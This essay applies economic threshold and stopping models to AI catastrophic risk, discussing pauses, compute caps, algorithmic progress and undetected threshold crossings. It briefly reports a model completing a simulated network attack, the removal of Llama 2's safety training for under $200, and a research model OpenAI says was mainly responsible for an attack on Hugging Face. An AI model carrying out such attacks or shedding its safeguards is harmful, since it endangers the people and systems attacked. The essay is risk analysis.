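Risk therefore depends on the time spent at each level. If a society takes two years to pass through a level instead of one, it accumulates twice as much risk there. If it stops permanently at a level with any hazard, the accumulated risk X grows without limit and catastrophe becomes certain in the long run.

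For step risk, leaving aside any spending on safety, they use

hazard rate = δ × A^α × (speed of progress)^ζ

where δ sets the overall size of the hazard, α determines how much riskier advanced steps are, and ζ determines how much speed matters. The hazard is zero when progress stops, provided ζ is above zero. If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference to the total risk of reaching a given level, as in the basic threshold model. If ζ is above 1, going slowly is safer, for example because people can prepare for one new system at a time but not for three at once.

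Suppose that the AI in use carries a 0.5% chance of catastrophe each month, whatever its capability level, and that each advance to a new level adds a 3% chance. If a developer advances every six months for two years, the four advances carry a combined risk of 11.5% (the step risk) and the 24 months carry a risk of 11.3% (the state risk), for a total of 21.5%. A two-year pause would remove the step risk but leave the state risk at 11.3%, because the existing models would still be in use.

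If the developer then resumes and makes the same four advances, it faces the step risk and two more years of state risk, for a total of 30.4%. The pause therefore increases the total risk unless people use it to reduce the risks that follow. If they halved both the monthly risk and the risk per advance, the total would be 21.4%, almost exactly what it would have been without the pause. A permanent pause avoids the risk from the four advances, but the state risk reaches 45% after ten years.

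These percentages are invented, and the pause looks much better if the state risk is lower. At 0.05% a month, the same pause adds only about one percentage point to the total risk, so even a modest improvement in safety outweighs it. People therefore disagree about pausing partly because they disagree about how dangerous existing models are.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that faster growth usually lowers the total risk, because it shortens the dangerous period and makes people rich enough to spend more on safety. In their illustrative simulation, leaping ten years ahead raises the chance of long-term survival by roughly 0.7 percentage points, from about 65%. In a later version of the paper (2025), they describe the growth rate that minimises risk as "typically positive".

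This result is weak support for speeding up AI in particular, because it concerns an acceleration of all technologies together, including protective ones. In one of the paper's examples, dangerous technology speeds up while safety measures improve at their old pace, and the chance of long-term survival falls to zero. AI developers who push capability ahead of safeguards are closer to that example than to the main result. The conclusion also depends on the hazard eventually falling towards zero, which is an assumption in the version with no safety policy.

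### A model of the jump itself

*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes a mechanism that could make danger jump at a particular level of capability. The mechanism comes from catastrophe theory, the mathematics of systems that change abruptly when conditions change smoothly. An example is a ball resting in a hollow while the ground slowly changes shape. The ball barely moves for a long time, then rolls away when the hollow flattens out.

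In Perrier's model, the position of the ball, x, stands for some feature of an AI system, such as how far its behaviour departs from what its developers intended. The shape of the ground depends on a control parameter, α. Below a critical value α_c, the system rests near zero and causes no loss. Above it, the system jumps to a large x and causes a loss Y that grows with x. The control parameter fluctuates at random, so it may cross α_c by chance. Perrier's theorem is that, for a large loss y,

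Pr(Y > y) = Pr(α ≥ α_c + η(y))

where η(y) is a margin that shrinks to zero as y grows. The probability of an enormous loss is then almost the same as the probability of crossing at all, and anyone who makes a crossing unlikely makes an enormous loss equally unlikely.

The theorem needs x to grow without limit as α approaches α_c from above. That is a strange assumption for AI, because it makes the loss greatest just past the critical value and smaller further on. The paper's own example doesn't satisfy it. Perrier uses a landscape of height

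V = x³ − αx

whose level points are where 3x² = α. For α above zero, the ball can rest at x = √(α/3), which is 0.1 when α is 0.03 and 1 when α is 3. The resting point starts at zero and moves away gradually, so there is no jump. For α below zero there is no resting point at all, although the model needs a safe one there. In this example the margin η(y) grows with the loss instead of shrinking.

If there is no loss below α_c, the probability of any loss is still at most the probability of crossing α_c. This follows from how Perrier defines the loss, and would hold for any model in which one side of the threshold is safe. The paper includes no data from AI systems, and Perrier leaves open what α would be. The candidates include computing power, a system's tendency to act on its own, and the intensity of attacks on it. The model therefore describes what a jump would look like but gives no reason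 to expect one.

### Do abilities arrive suddenly?

Evidence about jumps comes mostly from tests of ability. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones lacked it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

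In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in reply, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and earns credit only if every digit is correct. A model that gets 60% of digits right scores 8%, and one that gets 90% right scores 59%. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic, the sharp rise became steady. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they found in a large public collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

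The reply explains the jumps but doesn't remove them. Someone who needs a correct sum gets little use from four correct digits out of five, so the sudden rise in usefulness is real even if the underlying skill improves smoothly. The practical question became whether a smooth measure could predict that rise. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto showed that it sometimes could. For several supposedly emergent tasks, the results of weaker models were enough to forecast those of stronger ones.

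In October 2024, Anthropic wrote that capability was improving fairly smoothly with scale, but that it could not yet make confident predictions about how far a model was from a threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the possibility that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its safety argument.

Tests related to CB-2 show a gradual rise in capability so far. In results that Mowshowitz quotes, graders estimated that the work that teams submitted with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. No submission has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The increase in estimated time is large, but the models remain well short of replacing the experts. Mowshowitz expects a step change with some later model.

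### Thirty-two steps in a row

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and in 6 of 10 in a later test.

A small improvement at each step is enough to produce a rise like this. If the steps are independent and the model has the same chance of success at each, its chance of finishing is that chance raised to the 32nd power.

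| Success at each step | Chance of finishing all 32 | Chance of at least one finish in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.4% | 50% |
| 95% | 19% | 99% |
| 98% | 52% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 72% | over 99.9% |

Raising the success rate per step from 90% to 98% multiplies the chance of finishing by about 15. By the same calculation, finishing 3 attempts in 10 corresponds to 96.3% success per step, and finishing 6 in 10 corresponds to 98.4%. With only ten attempts, luck alone could easily produce that gap, so the second result may not reflect any improvement.

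Real steps differ in difficulty. If they were all equally hard, a model that averaged 16 steps would have about a 95.3% chance of passing each one and would finish roughly one attempt in five. But a model could also average 16 steps by getting that far every time and always failing at step 17. Learning to pass that step might take it from no completed attacks to many, while barely changing its score on a broad index of ability. An average over steps can hide such a barrier, so the smooth calculation shows how a sudden rise can happen but doesn't prove that this one happened that way.

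Whether the danger rises as suddenly as the completion rate depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. The last column of the table gives the chance of success for someone who can try 20 times. At 90% per step, this attacker already has an even chance, while the success rate for a single attempt still looks negligible. If a failed attempt alerts the defenders and ends the attack, the single-attempt column applies, and the danger stays low until the per-step rate is higher. The same model can therefore be much more dangerous to a company that misses the first intrusion than to one that notices it.

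## Does the dangerous level stay put?

Even if danger does jump at some level of AI capability, the threshold model works only if that level also stays fixed. Otherwise, a capability level that was safe in the past could become dangerous.

For AI, the dangerous level might move for two reasons. First, developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same computing power, so a dangerous level expressed in compute falls year by year. Second, the same ability can become more or less dangerous as attackers find better tools and defenders repair weak points.

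### How fast the compute requirement falls

Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a given level of performance. At 3× a year, matching a model's performance takes a third as much compute a year later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that takes 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022, when an equally good one would take about 1,000 in 2024.

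The figure of 3× goes back to a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and others on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the compute requirement halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a fall of 2.7× a year, with an interval of 1.8× to 6.4×. The estimate covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

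In December 2025, Ho and colleagues used the ability scores behind Epoch AI's index to make a new estimate. They assume that

C = k log F + b

where C is a model's ability, F is its training compute, k is the ability that a given proportional increase in compute buys, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they needed models that a developer had trained in the same way at different sizes. They had three such families, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models each, and the average k was 0.168. Any other model's b then follows from its ability and its compute. Among record-setting models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

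Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate of k. The Llama 2 family alone gives a yearly factor of 4, and the Llama 3.1 family alone gives 20. Ho and colleagues put the full range at 1× to 50×.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates without a formula the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given score on the Artificial Analysis index. For each of a range of scores, it finds every model that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model, and fits a line through those models over time. The median line falls 16× a year and a weighted average falls about 57×, which the title rounds to 60×.

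Individual lines are very noisy. The line for a score of 45 falls about 30,000× a year, partly because it starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less, and nobody believes that methods improved that much in a week. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote the December 2025 paper, objected that Grok 3 and one other compute-heavy model drove the whole result. The author reran the analysis without them and got 16× and 44×, and Shah accepted that this objection was wrong. He agreed that 3× is too low, but he still thinks the method overstates progress, because developers tune later models harder to the benchmarks and because the method leaves out the extra compute that reasoning models use when they answer.

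The full text of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* also includes forecasts by its author and Shah. A DeepSeek model had scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025 after training that used an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. The author expected someone to reach 65 within a year using a twentieth as many operations, and Shah expected a thirteenth as many. That year has passed, but a score of 65 led the whole field in November 2026, so Artificial Analysis has evidently made its index harder, and current scores can't be used to check the forecasts.

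Much of the gap between 3× and 60× arises because the estimates measure different things. The 2024 paper stops before reasoning models and ignores later training, while the two newer estimates include some of its effects. MIRI's also measures catching up, which is easier than leading because a follower knows that the goal is reachable and can train on the leader's outputs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion article that compares the estimates, puts the rate at about 10× a year for all of training, with a range of 2× to 50×. Its author suspects that better data explains much of this. At 10× a year, the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would bring a millionfold gain, and the two models' designs don't look different enough to account for it.

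The catch-up rate is the right rate for predicting when a less careful group could build what a leading lab has today, but it is also the least certain.

### What this does to a legal line

The EU's AI Act uses training compute as a sign of danger. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by restricting a model's access to the market or fining its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

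Suppose that some dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations to produce today, ten times the EU's line.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Needed in one year | Needed in two years | Time until 10²⁵ is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 6× | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| 16× | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.9 × 10²³ | 10 months |
| 60× | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 7 months |

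If the compute needed to produce a model with this ability falls by a factor of 3 each year, in two years it would still be slightly above the amount that triggers the presumption. If it falls by a factor of 6 each year, it would be little more than a quarter of that amount.

Political pressure is pushing the threshold up instead. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher one to spare their own firms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶ and review it regularly. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April 2026 tens of models were about to pass 10²⁵ and the Commission hadn't committed to a change. As of late July 2026, the official text still sets the threshold at 10²⁵.

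The line has to rise as models grow if it is meant to pick out the most advanced ones, but fall as methods improve if it is meant to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the figure, when necessary, in light of "algorithmic improvements" so that it reflects "the state of the art", which suits the first purpose better. A hidden threshold doesn't depend on the state of the art, just as the amount of pollutant that kills the fish in one lake doesn't go up because other lakes have become dirtier.

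The Commission can get round this problem by classifying a model below the Act's compute threshold on its capabilities or impact, but only if it knows enough about the model. The threshold also excludes inference, the compute a model uses when it answers, so a developer can make a reasoning model more capable by letting it work longer on each problem without bringing it closer to the threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds the same gap in the 10²⁶ reporting rule that the US government set in 2023 and later revoked.

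Proposals for international agreements face the same difficulty on a larger scale. Four of the proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) would ban training above a set amount of compute, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The strictest would also require licensing or monitoring above 10²². An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over eight years if the requirement fell 3× a year, or in just over two years if it fell 60× a year. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that a single consumer graphics card will eventually be able to train a catastrophically dangerous model, and that control through compute will then fail altogether. He concludes that governments that want to hold AI back for more than a few months would need to restrict some AI research as well as large training runs. Barnett works at MIRI and starts from the case for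 restraint, but his argument depends only on continued progress, and the rate of progress determines how soon control through compute fails.

### The same ability in a different world

Better algorithms don't shift a danger threshold based on measured ability, because a given score counts the same whether the model took 10²⁴ or 10²⁶ operations to train. But a model can become more dangerous after its release even if its parameters never change.

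One reason the dangerous level can move is that the software around a model can change. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports two scores, published on the same day, for one model on a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the program that passes the puzzles to the model and carries out its moves. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working context. Months of safe use with the standard harness would therefore be weak evidence that the model is safe with the better one, and anyone with access to the model can write a better harness later.

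How much a model does without supervision matters too. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose a scale of autonomy from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or start further agents. They would restrict access to a highly autonomous system even if its abilities alone didn't justify the restriction. A company can move a model up this scale by giving it a password and fewer checks on what it does.

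Safeguards also raise the level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous, for as long as they hold. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model with different safeguards, so they should get nearly the same score on any general index, but Fable 5.1 is harder to misuse. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from an open-weight Llama 2 model using under $200 of compute. If a thief copied a safeguarded model's weights, the dangerous level would drop back at once for everyone the thief shared them with.

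Defenders can also raise the dangerous level. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest using AI to find and patch weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers get the same tools. Anthropic first released Claude Mythos only to selected partners, partly to give security systems time to adapt, according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*. The DeepMind paper also proposes turning each capability threshold into a score on a dangerous-capability test, but someone would need to update that score as defences improve. If patching works, a score that signals danger today will be harmless in two years, and a developer that keeps the old threshold will hold back useful models for no reason.

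*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) treats adaptation as a field of policy in its own right. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given degree of spread, and divides the measures into avoiding harmful use, defending against it and remedying the damage. For a hospital that expects AI-assisted hackers, that could mean keeping patient records off the open internet, detecting an intrusion early and restoring the records from backups. These measures let the hospital survive a more capable attacker without changing what any model can do.

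Adaptation takes time, and its speed varies with the danger. A software company can send out a patch in days, though the patch protects only the customers who install it. A new vaccine usually takes much longer. Other changes lower the dangerous level. As hospitals and power companies hand more work to AI, a single failure does more damage, and a society can withstand less once Kasirzadeh's smaller harms have piled up. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, and the answer probably differs between hacking and biology.

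In some economic models, the dangerous level can move. Fudenberg and Koh let the safety threshold rise in their model of a race, and the stock of safety knowledge in Gan's model has a similar effect.

### What a safe record is worth when the level moves

In the earlier example, the threshold lies somewhere between 0 and 100, and levels up to 40 have proved safe. If the planner pauses at 40 and the threshold is fixed, there is no further risk. But if the threshold falls by 2 units a month, a threshold between 40 and 42 at the start of the month will be at or below 40 by the end. The chance of that is 2/60, or 3.3%, even though the stock has stayed at 40.

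More generally, with every remaining position equally likely,

risk this month = (rise in the stock − rise in the threshold) / R

where R is the width of the range that the planner hasn't yet ruled out, 60 at the start. A fall counts as a negative rise. If the stock rises no faster than the threshold, the risk is zero.

| Stock, per month | Threshold, per month | Risk in the first month | Risk over the first year |
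|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | unchanged | 0 | 0 |
| unchanged | falls 2 | 3.3% | 40% |
| falls 2 | falls 2 | 0 | 0 |
| rises 2 | falls 2 | 6.7% | 80% |
| rises 2 | rises 2 | 0 | 0 |
| rises 3 | rises 2 | 1.7% | 20% |

If the threshold is falling, a pause becomes more dangerous every month. The risk is 2/58 in the second month, and catastrophe is certain by the end of the thirtieth because the highest possible threshold has fallen to 40. The stopping level was 55 with a gain of 1 per unit and a loss of 45. If those values stay the same, it falls by 2 a month along with the threshold. It reaches 40 after seven and a half months, and from then on the planner should retreat by 2 units a month.

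If the dangerous level of pollution in a lake falls below the current level, a society can get back under it by emitting less than the lake clears. The AI frontier cannot fall, and Barnett points out that once a dangerous model exists, it may be impossible to prove to other countries that nobody has kept a copy. A falling threshold is therefore worse for AI than for most pollutants, because the planner may have no way to get back below it.

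A pause makes room for the stock to grow later if the threshold rises over time, but not in the basic model, where the threshold is fixed. If the threshold rises by 2 units a month, a planner who holds the stock at 40 for ten months can then let it climb to 60 without added risk. The case for pausing AI to let defences catch up depends on the threshold rising in this way.

Nobody knows the speed of the drift either. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be fixed or to be falling by 2 units a month, and the planner holds the stock at 40. The risk in the first month is half of 3.3%, or 1.7%. Twelve quiet months are certain if the threshold is fixed and have a 60% chance if it is falling, so a quiet year lowers the probability that it is falling from 50% to 37.5%. But if it is falling, only 36 of the range's original 60 units are left, so next month's risk is 37.5% of 2/36, or 2.1%. After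 a quiet year, the planner has good reason to be more confident that the threshold is fixed, but faces a higher monthly risk than at the start.

A fixed legal cap on compute is a pause of this kind. Suppose every developer obeys a cap of 10²⁵ operations, and the compute needed for a catastrophic model is somewhere between 10²⁵ and 10²⁸, with equal probability for each tenfold step. If better methods cut the compute needed to a third each year, the dangerous level falls by 0.48 of a tenfold step annually. The chance that it falls below the cap within the first year is 0.48/3, or 16%. If methods improve by 6× a year, the chance is 26%. The range is invented, but any fixed cap has this problem while methods improve.

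Without a cap, the stock and the threshold move toward each other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about 5× a year. If the requirement falls by 3× to 6× a year, that fall accounts for 40% to 53% of the narrowing of the gap on a logarithmic scale. A forecast based only on the growth of training runs would miss roughly half of the narrowing.

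### Can a better-defined stock hold the level still?

An economist can reply that all this comes from choosing the wrong stock. If better methods make each operation count for more, the planner should count effective compute. In the example of the cap, a run of 10²⁵ operations with methods three times as good would count as 3 × 10²⁵. The stock rises, the threshold stays fixed, and the standard results apply again. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies the gains from better hardware, more investment and better algorithms in this way, and gets growth in effective compute of about 10× a year.

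Stating the threshold in effective compute works if a better method improves efficiency by the same factor at every scale, but experiments suggest otherwise. In a comparison described in Epoch AI's article, the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. These runs were tiny, so the pattern may not carry over to the largest models. If it does, a developer cannot convert compute into effective compute without specifying the size of the run.

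*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme case, a model in which better algorithms raise capability only until their quality, A, equals training compute, T. Capability is A × T up to that point and T² beyond it. If T is 10, doubling A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but doubling A again adds nothing, even though effective compute, as usually calculated, rises to 200. Two systems with an effective compute of 200 could therefore differ in capability, and at a threshold of 200 one could be dangerous and the other safe.

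The drift also seems to differ between skills. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 versions of language models to estimate the best scores that developers usually reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. They fitted the relationship on earlier models and checked it on later ones. It held almost exactly on four of six benchmarks, but in mathematics the score attainable with the same compute kept rising. This fits poorly with a steady drift of 6× or 16× a year across all skills. Models may already have been close to the top score on some tests, which would hide further progress. If the difference is real, a single multiplier cannot adjust compute for both mathematics and other skills.

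A planner could use the capability index as the stock instead of compute. This would account for better algorithms, but a fixed threshold would also require a fixed set-up, because, as Ho and colleagues note, scores often depend heavily on the prompt, the surrounding software and the compute spent on each answer. The planner could give each model the highest score it has achieved with any set-up. The stock would then jump whenever someone found a better set-up, with no new model and no decision by the developer, as if last year's 400 tonnes in a lake turned out to have been 600.

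Safeguards and defences are harder to include in a stock-threshold model. The most complete solution is to define the stock as capability minus the level the world can absorb, so that catastrophe comes at zero. This fixes the threshold by definition but moves the uncertainty to the stock, and nobody knows whether its value today is −60 or −1. The stock also changes when a hospital installs a patch or a thief copies a model's weights, so no single developer controls it.

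## Could a dangerous level be crossed without anyone noticing?

In the examples so far, catastrophe follows as soon as the stock passes the threshold, so a planner who reaches 40 without harm knows that 40 is safe. Many real harms take longer to appear, so the absence of harm so far doesn't show that the threshold hasn't been crossed. The Greenland ice sheet may already be melting irreversibly, and a thief who copies an AI model's weights may wait a year before using them.

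Two economic models allow a threshold to be crossed unnoticed. In Guillouet and Martimort's model, crossing it raises the danger without any visible sign, and the planner can only choose how fast the stock grows. In Liski and Salanié's model, crossing it triggers a catastrophe after a random delay, and the planner can also reduce the stock in the meantime to limit the damage.

### A danger that starts silently

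In Guillouet and Martimort's model, the hazard rate jumps from 0 to a fixed value, Δ, at the threshold and stays there whatever the planner does. The planner cannot observe this jump, only the catastrophe if it happens.

The probability of surviving to time t depends on where the threshold is. If it still lies ahead of the stock, survival is certain. If the stock passed it u months ago, the probability of having survived since then is e^(−Δu). Averaging over all the possible positions of the threshold gives

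P(t) = 1 − Δe^(−Δt) × ∫ F(X(s)) e^(Δs) ds, integrated from 0 to t

Here X(s) is the stock at time s, and F(X(s)) is the probability that the threshold lies at or below it. The integral covers the whole history of the stock because an early crossing has had more time to cause a catastrophe than a late one.

The formula becomes simple if the stock makes one jump and then stays still. Suppose that a developer in the earlier example, where levels up to 40 have proved safe, jumps from 40 to 58. The chance that the jump crosses the threshold is 18/60, or 30%, so F(X(s)) is 0.3 from then on and the formula reduces to

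P(t) = 0.7 + 0.3e^(−Δt)

If a crossing brings a 10% chance of catastrophe each month, e^(−Δt) is 0.9 after one month and 0.28 after twelve. The probability of a quiet first month is 97%, the sum of a 70% chance that the developer did not cross the threshold and a 27% chance that it did but no catastrophe has happened yet. After one quiet month, the chance that the developer has crossed the threshold is therefore 27/97, or 28%.

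Liski and Salanié call this probability the legacy of the past. In general,

legacy = 1 − (1 − F(M)) / P(t)

where M is the highest level the stock has ever reached.

| Quiet months since the jump | Legacy | Chance of catastrophe in the next month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 28% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 24% | 2.4% |
| 6 | 19% | 1.9% |
| 12 | 11% | 1.1% |
| 24 | 3% | 0.3% |

If a crossing were obvious immediately, the legacy would drop from 30% to zero as soon as the developer reached 58 safely. With a delay, it takes two years to fall to 3%. How fast it falls depends on how soon a crossing would cause trouble. If a crossing had a 50% chance of causing trouble each month, six months without trouble would bring the legacy below 1%. If the chance were 1% a month, a full year without trouble would only lower it to 27.5%. Nobody knows which of these rates is closest to the truth for AI.

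### Why fast scaling makes silence uninformative

Guillouet and Martimort compare two histories that lead to the same stock. In one, the stock grew quickly long ago and has hardly changed since. In the other, it stayed low until a recent surge. In the first case, survival is good evidence that the threshold hasn't been crossed, because an early crossing would probably have caused a catastrophe by now, but in the second it is almost no evidence.

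The same thing happens in the example if the developer goes from 40 to 58 in equal monthly steps and assesses the situation at the end of the last month. The chance of crossing the threshold between 40 and 58 is 30% at any speed.

| Time taken from 40 to 58 | Share of crossings that have already caused a catastrophe | Legacy on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 10% | 28% |
| Three months | 19% | 26% |
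| One year | 46% | 19% |
| Three years | 76% | 9% |

A developer that takes three years to reach 58 without a catastrophe has fairly good reason to think that 58 is safe, whereas one that gets there in three months has learned very little. But the slow developer gets no warning either, because in these models only the catastrophe can reveal that the threshold has been crossed. Going slowly postpones any disaster and gives developers who avoid one better grounds for believing they are safe.

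Leading AI models typically stay in first place for only about seven weeks. If one of them crossed a dangerous level, and this created a 10% chance of catastrophe each month, there would still be an 84% chance that no catastrophe had happened by the time the next model took the lead. Developers who point out that the current generation has caused no catastrophe are therefore giving only weak evidence that it is safe to build on.

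### Why good news can call for more caution

Guillouet and Martimort model a planner who benefits from each addition to the stock and has to decide how fast to add to it. They describe three effects on that choice.

The irreversibility effect slows the planner down, because whatever the planner adds today permanently uses up room below the threshold. The effect would exist even if the planner knew exactly where the threshold was.

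The pseudo-learning effect slows the planner down further. Each quiet month makes it more likely that the threshold is still ahead, so there is more to gain from caution than if it had already been crossed. Quiet months can therefore be a reason to go more slowly, although people usually treat them as a reason to speed up.

The end-of-support effect works in the opposite direction. As the stock nears the highest level where the threshold could be, the planner becomes almost certain that the stock has already passed the threshold and speeds up again.

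In the paper's numerical example, there is a 90% chance that the threshold was at the starting point and a 10% chance that it is at 10. A planner who ignores the danger would choose a rate of 2. The uncertain planner starts at 1.85, while one who knew that the threshold was at 10 would start at 0.59. After about five periods without a catastrophe, the chance that the threshold was at the starting point has fallen to about 6%. From then until the stock reaches 10, the uncertain planner goes more slowly than the one who knew. The end-of-support effect changes the final rate by only about a millionth in this example.

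This model fits AI badly in one way, because its planner benefits only from adding to the stock, so stopping for good would be as bad as the catastrophe. The planner therefore always ends up passing the highest possible threshold and chooses only when to do so. An AI developer could stop and still earn money from its existing models, so Liski and Salanié's model is the better guide to whether to stop.

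### When a planner should press on, and when to pull back

Liski and Salanié compare their planner to a skater on thin ice. The first crack is the trigger, but the ice may hold for a while, and a skater who turns back will be nearer the shore when it breaks.

They start with two extreme cases. A planner who knows that no crossing has happened should stop raising the stock at a level they call Q_E (E for experimentation), where

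G = k × h(Q) × L

G, h(Q) and L mean the same as in the basic stopping rule. The factor k makes the loss smaller because it lies in the future:

k = λ / (λ + r)

where λ is the rate at which a triggered catastrophe arrives and r is the discount rate. If the average wait is 20 years and the discount rate is 5%, k is 0.5. The stopping level in the earlier example, with a gain of 1 and a loss of 45, then rises from 55 to 77.5. If the average wait is under ten months, as it is with a hazard of 10% a month, the stopping level rises only to about 57.

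A planner who knows that a catastrophe is on its way should aim for a different level, Q_D (D for damages), where

G = k × L′

L′ is the amount by which one more unit of stock increases the loss. The catastrophe has already happened, so the probability of triggering it drops out of the formula and only L′ matters.

Real planners are somewhere in between. If the legacy is π, Liski and Salanié's condition for where a rising stock should stop is a weighted average of the two:

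G = k × [(1 − π) × h(Q) × L + π × L′]

The effect of a higher legacy depends on which of the two levels is higher.

Q_D is above Q_E when the size of the loss hardly depends on the stock, so that pulling back would not help much. In the earlier example, the loss is 45 whatever the stock is, and L′ is zero. Leaving out the small correction for delay, the planner should stop at

100 − 45 × (1 − π)

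This is 55 if the legacy at that point is zero, 64 if it is 20% and 73 if it is 40%. The next unit can trigger a catastrophe only if nothing has triggered it yet, so the more likely an earlier crossing is, the less the next unit adds to the danger. Liski and Salanié call this reasoning fatalism. In a simple model of a carbon budget, they find a critical legacy above which the best plan is never to stop, even though that makes the catastrophe certain.

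Q_D is below Q_E when a higher stock would make the catastrophe much worse. The planner then has a reason to retreat while the danger may still be pending. Suppose each unit of stock brings a benefit of 0.01 a month but adds 0.5 to the damage if the catastrophe arrives while that unit is in place. With a 10% monthly hazard after a crossing, the chance that the catastrophe arrives in a given month is a tenth of the legacy. Keeping the unit is worthwhile only if

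0.1 × legacy × 0.5 < 0.01

that is, if the legacy is below 20%. After the jump from 40 to 58 the legacy is 30%, so the planner should retreat, assuming that moving up and down costs nothing. After six quiet months the legacy is 19%, and the planner should go back up to 58. The return adds no new risk of a crossing, because the stock has been there before. Going past 58 would add risk, and it would make sense only if 58 were below Q_E.

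Planners can draw opposite conclusions from the same information about the past. Liski and Salanié give the example of an epidemic in which too many infections could make the health system collapse. If the planner cares mostly about economic output, the best stopping point is 50 infections (in the model's units) with no legacy and 110 when a collapse is certain. If the planner cares mostly about preventing deaths and starts with 230 infections, even a small legacy justifies a complete lockdown at first. The planner relaxes the lockdown as months pass without a collapse, and infections climb back to 230. A higher legacy makes the lockdown longer, but infections still return to 230.

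Liski and Salanié suggest that beliefs about legacy could explain why Sweden was more lenient than Finland and Norway during Covid-19. Sweden's state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, argued that nobody could really contain the virus and that lockdowns would only delay the inevitable. The governments of Finland and Norway seem to have thought they could still prevent the worst. Liski and Salanié made this interpretation after the event and don't measure what any of the governments believed.

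### What could delay the harm from AI

Both models depend on a delay between something going wrong and the harm appearing, but neither was designed for AI or includes direct tests for dangerous abilities. With AI, such a delay could arise in at least four ways, which differ in whether pulling back would help.

Developers use models internally before they release them, or without ever releasing them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company had no plans to release was mainly responsible for a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. An outsider who judged the danger by OpenAI's released models would have been measuring the wrong stock. Competition gives developers another reason to keep their best models to themselves. Retreating from a dangerous level works well in this case, at least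 if the model has not already spread, because the developer can switch it off. OpenAI quarantined the model's weights after the attack.

Theft of weights is the opposite case. Suppose a thief copies a dangerous model in March and uses it the following year. The harm became possible in March, but nothing seems wrong until the attack. Nothing the developer does with its own copies affects the thief's.

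Both threshold models assume that a triggered catastrophe arrives at a constant rate, so each quiet month is equally strong evidence that none has been triggered. Liski and Salanié say they chose this assumption for tractability. A stolen AI model also breaks it, because the thief may wait for a war or an election. If the thief is certain to wait at least two years, 24 quiet months leave a legacy of 30% unchanged, whereas a constant hazard of 10% a month would have reduced it to 3%.

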